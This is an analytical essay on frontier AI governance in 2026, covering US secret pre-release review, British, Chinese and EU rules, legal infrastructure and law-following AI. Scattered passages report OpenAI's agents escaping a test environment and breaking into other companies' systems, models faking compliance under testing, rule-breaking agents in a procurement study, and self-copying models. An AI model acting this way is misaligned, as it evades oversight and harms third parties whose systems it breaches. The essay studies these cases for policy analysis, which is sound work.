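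All this happened before the voluntary framework existed. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and went through it with the large developers at the White House on 4 August, but they won't publish it. The order classifies the tests but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified was no reason to broadcast it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

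Outsiders know about the framework mostly through people familiar with the briefing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either phrase. It appears to leave out open-weight models. Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and must limit their own staff's access during the review. Limiting access would reduce the risk from using an unreleased model inside the company, but only for the final weeks before launch. OpenAI's agents began preparing their escape in early May, while the company was still evaluating an unreleased model.

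Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and the legal authority for it. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official list, which includes the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI laboratories. The messages, dated from 25 June to 17 September, name partners the government had cleared to use a model before release. Official clearance therefore continued for at least twelve weeks. The only record listed on legal authority is a draft executive order from 24 May.

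Outsiders don't know whether a developer could refuse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says a developer has no room to decline once the White House decides its model is a security risk (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The secrecy also hides whether the reviews have ever caught a danger that the developer had missed, which is the evidence that would matter most to an argument about safety.

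### Did the technology force the government's hand?

The Trump administration came to office opposed to this kind of regulation and revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on its first day. PBS reported that when Trump signed the June order, the White House insisted it was not overseeing all new models, because that would chill "free speech and innovation". A law firm's note on Mondaq attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. Axios' source likewise said that officials stepped in over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" abilities, not because they wanted stricter regulation. If even this government ended up approving releases one by one, perhaps any government would.

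But officials had other tools. CAISI has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, by agreement. The James Madison Institute describes a proposal for laboratories to show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks early, which would need no new law. The administration had also given up an existing source of early warning. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Biden's order had the Commerce Department collect the results of developers' safety tests. A government that gives up such warning will have fewer options in an emergency. This may explain why an export letter looked like the only choice on a Friday evening in June, but it doesn't show that the situation was unavoidable.

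*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* compares the June measures with the administration's offer of privileged access to federal money for universities that accept new obligations. In both cases the White House controls access to something valuable and keeps wide discretion over who gets it. The essay adds that a compulsory permit system would have needed a statute, so the measures may have been "voluntary" more because of the limits on the president's legal authority than because of any reluctance to regulate.

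Frontier developers had worked for years without official approval, so approval isn't necessary for building frontier models. Those years are weaker evidence that people can be kept safe without approval, because the models of 2023 could do much less damage than later ones. Even if technology did force the government to act, something other than approval might have kept people safe.

Four kinds of evidence would help to show whether officials were forced or chose:

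- **How they treat similar models.** If ability drove the decisions, equally capable models should get equal treatment. The GPT-5.6 request fits this. But Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking skills, and the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. The framework's silence on open-weight models fits badly too, since the best Chinese ones are close to the American frontier and nobody can recall them.
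- **What officials considered.** The withheld records might show that they looked at voluntary testing and a quick fix and found them inadequate, or that they never discussed them.
- **What their successors do.** If a president with a different style of government keeps the approvals, the technology is the likelier cause.
- **What other governments do about the same models.** Officials in London and Brussels face much the same hacking risks under quite different laws.

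The record so far suggests that new hacking abilities explain why the government acted in 2026 and not in 2024, but not why it acted through a private letter and an unpublished framework. American law and politics explain that much better.

### Britain

Britain requires neither approval nor registration for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models with developers' permission. Some frontier development takes place in Britain, since Google DeepMind, which is owned by an American company, has its headquarters in London.

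On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has members from three parties, published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety and security. It warns that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It identifies ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, of independent checks on developers' safety claims, of controls on training and internal use, and of a "power to stop". Such a power would still fall short of a licensing regime. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

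The prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared to move in the same direction. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript of Burnham's exchange with the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 30 November. Burnham read from a letter in which AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. He called for "a new conversation about AI".

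A week later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law. According to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), he said that testing before release should not become a legal requirement, that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it legislated, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. Officials also feared that creating a new regulator might end AISI's early access to American models. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

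Taken literally, Reynolds's claim about single countries is wrong. South Korea has had a general AI law since January 2026, with safety duties for models trained on very large amounts of computing power. He presumably meant that no country could make such a law work alone, and on that reading his worry about access is reasonable. A developer might skip a market of about 70 million people if complying cost more than it could earn there. The European Union is some evidence against him, because Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide in July while European duties were in force. But the EU has more than six times as many people, so developers have a stronger reason to accept its rules.

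The absence of a licensing law doesn't guarantee access either. British users lost Fable 5 on 12 June because of a letter from Washington, and nothing in British law could have prevented it. AISI's position also depends on American decisions. One of the open questions Conner lists about the secret framework is whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### China and the European Union

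Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials call this filing, but a company can't launch the service until they accept the filing, so it works much like approval. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. The rules exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a laboratory needs no permission to train a model.

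Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI work close to the frontier under these rules, so a check before public launch is compatible with building very capable models. But the Chinese checks concentrate on content. The technical standard behind them lists 31 risks, from undermining the socialist system to infringing copyright, and a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers, so we can learn little from these checks about the safety that Western supporters of licensing want.

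The EU requires registration, in the sense that developers must notify the European Commission of some models, but they don't need approval to release them. Since August 2025, developers that put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had to publish a summary of its training data. They must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk". Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The law presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 is above that threshold and the Swiss model Apertus is below it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

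| Place | Approval, registration or neither | Frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Neither under federal law; approval in practice for some closed models since June 2026 | Yes, by the leading developers |
| Britain | Neither; voluntary testing | Some, at Google DeepMind |
| China | Filing that works much like approval, for public services only | Close behind the American frontier |
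| European Union | Registration of the largest models | Little; Mistral, in Paris, trails the leaders |

Europe was already behind when its legal duties took effect, and American developers who sell there have to meet them too, so European law shouldn't be blamed for the last row. With so few places to compare, differences in capital, chips and talent could easily explain the whole pattern.

The European rules are still the closest to a working substitute for licensing. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, demand access for its own tests, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. European law therefore combines notification, testing and the power to stop a model in a published statute. But it doesn't make developers wait before publishing a model's weights.

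## Does frontier AI need positive law?

In June 2026 the American government used export law to force Anthropic's best models offline, and in November Anthropic used company law to sell its shares to the public. Frontier AI might therefore need law in three different ways, and someone can accept one of these claims while rejecting the others. It might need law to create the companies that build it and the property they own, to let outsiders oversee those companies, or to govern AI systems themselves, through legal duties or through training that makes them obey the law.

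Whether frontier AI needs law also depends on what counts as law. Positive law includes even the August 1945 decree that put Beria in charge of the Soviet bomb project. By this definition, any state-run project has a legal basis, so the claim that frontier AI needs law is informative only if it is about a particular kind of law, such as contract law that courts enforce or company law that lets strangers buy shares.

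### Companies, chips and secrets

A company exists because the law treats it as an owner separate from its shareholders. It can buy chips, borrow money and sue in its own name. Its shareholders usually lose no more than they invested if it fails, and their personal creditors can't seize its chips. Someone who bought ten Anthropic shares in November did not need to know or trust the other shareholders, which is one reason a single company could raise $81 billion.

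Public registers also support frontier AI, though less visibly, by helping companies borrow against their equipment. Hadfield explains that land can serve as security for a loan because a register shows who owns it, and that similar registers cover machinery and stock. Lenders accept chips as security too. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. A lender can record its claim on such equipment in a public register, so the borrower can't quietly pledge the same chips twice.

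Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements help developers keep their methods from rivals, but developers can do without some protections that other industries have. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. These companies have reached the frontier even though engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

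This supports a claim about only one route to frontier AI, which is private funding. Private companies could hardly raise today's sums from strangers without company law, property law and enforceable contracts, but a state-funded laboratory would not need to sell shares.

### Hadfield on legal infrastructure

Most debate about AI governance concerns which rules to adopt. Hadfield argues that this debate neglects "legal infrastructure", the institutions and processes through which people make and apply rules. This infrastructure attracts little attention until it stops working.

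One of her examples comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. He proposed testing an AI agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website. The agent might order goods from a factory, hire a designer and sell to thousands of customers. If it never pays the designer, contract law already covers this, so a new rule would not help. The designer needs a name and an address where a court can send papers. When a corporation fails to pay, the designer can find both in a public register, but no such register exists for AI agents.

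States have faced this difficulty before. Hadfield recounts that the Qin state in China imposed surnames on its people from the fourth century BCE, and that European governments did the same about a thousand years later, because officials needed to identify people to tax them.

Hadfield considers a private alternative in a footnote. A payment network could require each agent to have an owner on file and expel agents that cheat, but this would manage relations only among the network's members. A designer who had never joined would have no claim under its rules, and rival networks might not recognise each other's records. She concludes that relations with third parties require public registration. This claim of necessity is more convincing than most because she explains where the private alternative fails.

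*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further. It describes a design in which each agent is registered property tied to an identified person, and software checks each act in advance against a machine-readable legal document. It calls infrastructure of this kind "a precondition for the continued function of any legal, property and economic system" that includes both people and autonomous machines.

That is too strong as a description of the present. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal needed no register of agents, because the customer knew whose chatbot it was. The paper reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI tested very capable models without adequate safeguards. The court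 has not decided the case, but California knew whom to sue. A register matters most when an agent's owner is unknown, which may become common if agents trade with each other in large numbers.

### Merchants, diamond dealers and ranchers

Licences and damages are legal institutions, so they need law by definition. A more informative claim is that nobody can oversee an unwilling developer without public enforcement. Even the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose depend on such enforcement, since the state would force developers to hire one. The best challenge to this claim comes from groups that have kept order among themselves with little help from state courts.

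The economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast showed in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990) how this could have worked at the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from across Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In their model, a merchant deals with a new partner each time. An honest trade is worth 1 to each side, while cheating an honest partner is worth *α*, which is more than 1. Before trading, a merchant pays *Q* to ask a private judge whether the partner has failed to pay an earlier judgment. A merchant who is cheated pays *C* to complain, and the judge can award damages of *J* but cannot force anyone to pay them. Nobody will trade with a merchant who has an unpaid judgment. In a slightly simplified form, everybody stays honest if

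*δ(1 − Q)/(1 − δ) ≥ J ≥ max(α − 1, C)*

where *δ* is the weight a merchant gives to the next trade compared with this one. The left side is the value of all future trade. It has to exceed the damages, or a cheat will walk away instead of paying. The damages have to exceed both the gain from cheating and the cost of complaining.

If *δ* is 0.9, *Q* is 0.1, *C* is 0.5 and *α* is 3, future trade is worth 8.1, and damages of 2.5 keep everybody honest. But if someone could steal an asset worth 50 honest trades, damages would have to be at least 49. That is more than future trade is worth, so the thief would take the asset and never come back. The weights of a frontier model could easily be such an asset.

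It is doubtful that the fairs worked this way. The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that public courts did much of the enforcing. The counts of Champagne appointed wardens who judged disputes and could ban all of a town's merchants from the fairs if the town did not make its debtors pay. The model shows that reputation can replace official enforcement under certain conditions, but Champagne is a poor example of it.

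The New York diamond trade is a better example. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, describes how dealers passed valuable stones to each other on little more than a handshake. The roughly 2,000 members of the Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators, and the club could fine or expel a member who went to court instead. Diamond exchanges around the world would post the picture of any dealer who ignored an award. Many dealers also belonged to the same close religious communities, so a cheat risked losing friends as well as business. Even so, New York courts would enforce the club's awards as a last resort.

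Robert Ellickson, another legal scholar, studied ranchers in Shasta County, California, for *Order without Law* (1991). When one rancher's cattle strayed onto another's land, the neighbours usually settled it between themselves, and many were mistaken about the law. They kept a rough mental account of favours and damage, and used gossip against anyone who fell too far behind. Ellickson thought such norms work in close-knit groups, whose members deal with each other often and know what the others have done. When a car hit a cow on the highway, the driver was usually an insured stranger, and people turned to the law.

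Reputation could also enforce some agreements in AI. There are few frontier developers, chip makers and large cloud companies, they deal with each other repeatedly, and each would suffer if the others stopped doing business with it. They could probably settle many disputes over late deliveries or computing bills without a court. But Anthropic's public share sale involved huge numbers of strangers, who could not have relied on word of mouth.

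Private ordering is a much worse substitute for public oversight of safety. A cheated diamond dealer can complain to the club as a member, but people harmed by an engineered pathogen don't belong to any club of AI developers. Business partners might also keep dealing with the developer responsible if it had the best model. A private group will punish harm to outsiders only if its members expect to suffer for it too, for instance because they fear new legislation.

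### Growth without secure legal rights in China

China's growth after 1978 tests whether a whole economy needs law, because owners there could not rely on courts to protect them. It fits badly with Parsons's view of law. In *Law, Finance, and Economic Growth in China* (2005), the economists Franklin Allen, Jun Qian and Meijun Qian found that China's private firms, which had the least access to formal law and finance, grew faster than state-owned and listed companies. Reputation and personal relationships partly substituted for contracts.

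Local officials gave firms much of the protection that property law usually provides. Township and village enterprises, rural Chinese firms that usually belonged to the local community, employed about 28 million people in 1978 and 135 million by 1996. Townships and counties kept part of the taxes that local firms paid, and their leaders could win promotion if the economy grew, so officials had good reason to protect successful firms instead of seizing them. Some private entrepreneurs registered their firms as collectives to get this protection.

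This arrangement worked for far more people than a diamond exchange does, but it also worked only under certain conditions. Officials could protect a firm only within their own territory and term of office, and only while the firm's success helped them. A good deal of foreign investment came through Hong Kong, where investors could use British-style courts. Most of the rural enterprises became privately owned from the late 1990s onward, and China strengthened its formal law as the economy became more complex. It amended its constitution in 2004 to protect private property and passed a general property law in 2007.

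China's growth refutes the claim that a large economy cannot industrialise without secure legal property rights. It does not show that anyone can build frontier AI without them, because China's frontier developers appeared after it had company law, patents and commercial courts. One of them, Zhipu, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Political protection still matters to these companies, but they also use formal law.

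### Law-following AI

Laws about companies may not be enough when AI agents do much of the companies' work. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. The agents would still be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law.

The proposal would also impose legal duties directly on the agents. O'Keefe and colleagues call an entity a "legal actor" if the law gives it duties and treats its actions as its own. A legal actor need not have any rights, so this status is less than legal personhood. They compare an AI agent to a knife that could sense it was about to be used in a murder and retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require the knife to do this without giving it the right to vote.

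Many crimes require intention, and critics doubt that software can intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that intention may consist largely of a plan or disposition to pursue a goal, which an AI system can have whether or not it has feelings. They add that courts could choose whichever test of intention best protects the public, without settling the philosophical question.

Their main worry is "AI henchmen". A corrupt official who wants to spy on opponents has to find people who will do it, and some may refuse or tell others. An agent that just follows instructions would do neither. Suing afterwards may not help, because legal immunities often protect governments and their staff. The case for designing agents to obey the law is therefore strongest in government, where lawsuits, the most obvious alternative, are weakest. Designing agents this way would also address part of the problem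 with Aschenbrenner's state project, in which AI would replace the officers who might have refused an illegal order.

O'Keefe and colleagues recommend law-following AI as a complement to liability, but don't claim that nothing else could work. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) go further in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, writing that complying with the law is "necessary, but not sufficient" for AI systems to behave safely and ethically. They also insist that it is no substitute for regulating AI companies.

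Legal alignment, in this sense, includes using lawyers' methods of interpretation as well as obeying the law. If a system's instructions say only "respect privacy" and a user asks it to identify the owner of an anonymous account, it could look at how people decided similar cases and consider what the instruction was for. Developers could also borrow from legal relationships. For example, an assistant that spends a user's money could follow the rules for human agents, who must stay within their authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when instructions are unclear.

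The claim that law as a whole is necessary is hard to defend. Kolt and colleagues themselves accept that obeying an unjust law can be wrong and that civil disobedience is sometimes right, so an ethical system might occasionally break the law. It is much easier to argue that a safe system must not murder, steal or hack, but a developer could teach a system to avoid those things for moral reasons, without mentioning any statute.

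O'Keefe and colleagues' best reason for preferring law is that laws come from elected legislatures and courts, at least in democracies, and so have a better claim to bind everyone than a company's values do. In early 2024, for example, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and many people complained that the company was imposing its employees' politics. The argument is a good one for choosing law over company values when the two conflict, but it does not show that systems trained on company values are unsafe.

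The argument would weaken if AI systems helped to write the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that AI can already draft legislation and write opinions like those of judges. If AI agents come to shape the rules that bind them, those rules will have less of the human origin that gives law its authority.

### Will AI systems obey the law?

Even good laws help only if AI systems comply. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal part of the proposal is quite feasible, because some legal systems already give duties to entities that are not legal persons. A Spanish investment fund, for example, has its own tax number and assets and can be sued. A government could require each AI agent to have a similar pool of money for paying fines. It could also require agents to get official approval before operating, as the fund must.

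The technical part is much less certain. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that present training methods give no strong guarantee that advanced agents will obey. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which a system behaves lawfully when it recognises a test but differently once supervision weakens. She also sees a dilemma in choosing what to train for, since a system that follows only the letter of the law may look for loopholes, while one that follows the spirit has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the arguments about values that relying on law was meant to avoid. Legal interpretation helps a little, because judges have faced the same problem for centuries and narrowed the range of acceptable answers, but they still disagree.

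There is already evidence that putting a rule in an AI system's instructions is not enough to ensure compliance. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company and buy toner cartridges from one of five sellers. The instructions said that state law required environmentally certified sellers for purchases over $1,000, but also told the assistant to be careful with money. The cheapest certified seller charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Across all versions of the test, the most compliant model chose a certified seller 89.5% of the time and the least compliant 43.5%.

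When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell in seven models and stayed at 100% in the other five. In Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it fell from 100% to 34%. The fine equalled the saving from breaking the law, so a company that expected to pay it one time in ten would lose only $240 on average. Some models apparently treated the fine as a price. People can do the same. In a well-known study of daycare centres, parents collected their children later once the centres introduced a fine for lateness.

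The models were mostly freely downloadable and less capable than the best of late 2026, and the test used a single rule, so it cannot show how well a frontier model would do if its developer had trained it specifically to obey the law. But *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), a separate test, also found that agents tend to put their task ahead of legal limits. Okamoto and colleagues also found that neither standard test scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained their models predicted which models would comply, so a buyer would have to test compliance directly.

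### Company rules and software limits

AI systems do not yet have legal duties of their own, so the rules on what a model may do come mostly from companies. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which ranks the instructions a model should follow and requires it to comply with applicable law. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution", whose original version drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

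These rules apply in every conversation with hundreds of millions of people, a scale no diamond exchange could match. Developers have therefore been able to release frontier models without any law that binds the models themselves. But the rules work only as well as the training does. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 refused between 85% and 99% of the requests it should have refused. Even at 99%, a model would answer 10,000 of every million such requests. The rules also depend on the company's wish to keep them, since it can rewrite them without a vote, and people who download a model's weights can often train the rules away.

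Software can also limit what an agent can do, whatever it has learned. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point to application programming interfaces (APIs), fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. An agent that books a flight has to use the requests the airline's API accepts, and the API can require a login, a payment limit or the customer's confirmation. A human assistant can ignore an instruction and face the consequences later, but an API can make a forbidden purchase impossible. Desai and Riedl think this constraint may be stronger than the discipline that law imposes on human agents.

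This is a real substitute for some legal duties, and it is easy to adopt because businesses already use APIs for ordinary commerce. It works only if the agent uses the interface that the other computer's owner has provided. OpenAI's agents did not when they escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Someone also has to decide which requests a computer should accept, and a fraudster who owns the computer will decide differently from an airline.

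### Veitch on power that escapes the law

Unlike most people who call for more law, the legal philosopher Scott Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI companies depend on legal power to grow, while the systems they build are moving out of the law's reach, a sequence he summarises as "legal first, a-legal later".

Veitch calls the first stage "venture legalism". Companies use legal rights and loopholes to make risky but very profitable investments, for instance when they collect text and pictures from the internet to train models. Copyright owners and the companies disagree about whether this is legal, but both accept that the question can be settled by law. In the second stage, systems reason and act in ways that their makers did not choose and cannot predict. Veitch calls this power "a-legal" because he thinks the categories of legal and illegal do not fit it. An algorithm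 is not a legal person and does not fear prison, so he compares applying law to it with "reading a criminal law statute to a horse". He expects dictatorships to have the same trouble as democracies, since they cannot frighten an algorithm either.

Veitch adds that law often protects power instead of restraining it. For example, until the 1990s, English law did not treat a husband's rape of his wife as a crime. He thinks making AI companies properly accountable would mean giving up parts of property law and other legal foundations of a capitalist economy.

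Courts have had more success with the first stage than he suggests. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. That November a Munich court applied an ordinary legal category to the contents of a neural network, holding that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models counted as copies inside the models.

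The horse also makes a poor comparison. Horses can't read statutes, but the law governs them fairly well by making their keepers pay for much of the damage they do. The Air Canada case worked in the same way. Unlike horses, AI systems can read the law and understand it well enough, but it is difficult to get them to follow it. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations that Okamoto and colleagues recorded, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning before breaking it.

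Veitch's worry is much more serious when an AI system has no keeper whom a court can reach. He describes agents that can hold money, pay for their own computing and run on blockchains, which are records shared among many computers and controlled by no single owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 warning from Anthropic that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without a data centre. If anyone could identify the company that released such an agent, a court could fine that company, but the fine would not stop the copies. The law would have to apply earlier, while the developer still controlled the system.

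Law can therefore be necessary for building frontier AI privately and still not be enough to govern it. The laws that help a company sell shares and borrow against its chips do not require it to test a model, and they have no effect on an agent that has escaped. Some of them also make oversight harder. Hadfield points out that regulators can buy a car and crash it, or take apart a medical device, but trade secrecy keeps them from studying a frontier model this way. A registry like hers could obtain some of the information that companies keep secret, but a government has to pass a separate law to create one.

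## Which assumptions about AI development do these claims rest on?

The arguments for private capital, a state project, licensing and law all depend on how AI will develop. OpenAI wanted ordinary shares because it expected ever larger computing bills, and Aschenbrenner expected a government project because he thought superintelligence would arrive by about 2030. The main objection to such claims is that they build a disputed forecast into the conditions C and then treat the conclusion as a fact about institutions. Five forecasts matter most:

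1. Progress needs ever more computing power.
2. Only a few developers will be able to build frontier models.
3. Progress is too fast for ordinary law-making.
4. Dangerous abilities arrive before defences against them.
5. Rivalry punishes anyone who chooses a different path.

### Does progress need ever more computing power?

Developers behave as if frontier AI will keep needing more computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also finds that the capacity of the largest single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. This growth may not last, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a June 2026 projection that the capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed their cash from operations in the third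 quarter of that year.

Spending shows what developers believe, and they could be wrong. The theory behind it comes from 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls only slowly as computing power *C* grows:

*loss ∝ C^(−0.05)*

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11%. If nothing else changed, steady progress would therefore need exponential growth in computing power.

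But other things do change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures that OpenAI published in November for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 (about 2% a year in perplexity itself) and by 0.156 a year after February 2026 (about 14%), which is about seven times as fast. The world's stock of chips did not start growing seven times faster in February, so better methods probably explain much of the change.

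*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, suggests a more mundane explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, the curve is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it will flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a further doubt, that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who mentions Ord's doubt, thinks this unlikely, though OpenAI admits that its test data are limited.

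Broader measures of ability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR, which published Cotra and Denain's analysis. The hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing out more text before they answer, so an improvement in raw prediction may not bring an equal improvement in ability.

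The flat part of OpenAI's curve is better evidence than the steep part. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all the progress came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports a similar result for open-weight models. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to closed models.

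Later training uses computers too, as do the experiments that lead to better methods. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, cuts that share to less than half after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic probably gave its researchers. One version of the calculation uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

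*software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45*

Here labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Small laboratories have another handicap, because many new methods help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

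The assumption therefore looks sound for a laboratory's total computing power but weak for the size of any one training run. OpenAI's case for investors needs it to hold only for total computing power, since the company must pay for all its computers, but licensing laws that count the operations in a single run need it to hold for individual runs.

### Will only a few developers be able to build frontier models?

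Each year, frontier training runs have become about 2.4 times as expensive, while Ball estimates that any given ability becomes about ten times cheaper. Ball attributes the fall in cost to cheaper chips and to improvements in algorithms of around 400% a year. So the frontier can stay with a few developers while last year's abilities spread widely. People who argue about "diffusion" are often talking about different things, some about the frontier and others about the abilities that spread.

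The lag between the best closed and open-weight models shows how fast the spread has been. Epoch AI estimated it at about a year in November 2024 and about three months in October 2025. Both estimates use test scores from released models, and they probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Developers can tune a model to do well on known tests, and the leading companies have better models that are unreleased. OpenAI's perplexity chart, for example, includes an internal model that is ahead of everything the company has released. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish weights. Most of these companies spent a lot of money on their models, and they could stop giving them away.

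Decentralised training might let people without a giant data centre take part in frontier AI development. The chips in a training run ordinarily exchange results constantly, so they have to be close together. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. It cut communication 500-fold in their tests. In 2024 a start-up, Prime Intellect, used a version of it on computers across three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10²² operations, while Grok 3, released a few months later, took more than 6,000 times as many.

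Decentralised training has so far produced small models and doesn't threaten the leading developers. It could still make training harder to detect for inspectors who look for large clusters, particularly because reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many sites than pretraining. For the next few years, there will probably be few developers at the frontier and many a year or so behind.

### Is progress too fast for ordinary law-making?

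According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Growth sped up in April 2024, around the time models trained to reason appeared. Of the four measures Epoch AI checked, one showed no acceleration.

It is less clear whether progress is still speeding up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and in Anthropic's about twofold in late 2025, and that the companies may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. A legislature can adapt to a single doubling, but it would have much more trouble if AI kept making AI research faster.

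Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, because it is already better at the work than he had realised. But he is only moderately more confident that progress would then feed on itself until it produced superintelligence, and he calls such an explosion "far from inevitable". Research has roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power holding it back. This refutes the most extreme versions of the bottleneck argument, but the shortage could still appear later.

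In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2060 for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a similar survey a year later, the median date was 2047. The estimate moved 13 years in one year and could move again in either direction, so it is a poor basis for claiming that an institution must exist by a certain date.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for long timelines. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They argue that new methods have to become products and people then have to change how they work, which takes decades however quickly the methods improve. Factories, for instance, needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because they had to rearrange their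 buildings and retrain their workers. On this view, legislators have time to respond to harms as they appear, and should concentrate on making society resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting who may build powerful models, partly because that would concentrate power.

Hadfield disagrees, because she expects AI to change how people make economic decisions and how legal systems work, and to bring in autonomous agents that no legal system yet covers. Passing more rules through the usual channels would then be inadequate. Her claim is conditional on AI developing "in the way those building it and funding it expect". She also notes that leading scientists disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think AI could threaten human existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them, thinks this is ridiculous.

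Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that most of the economy will change more slowly than the models do. A hospital, for example, may take ten years to reorganise itself around AI. But this is less reassuring about safety, because a criminal can use a new hacking tool the day it comes out, and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies before OpenAI had released the model.

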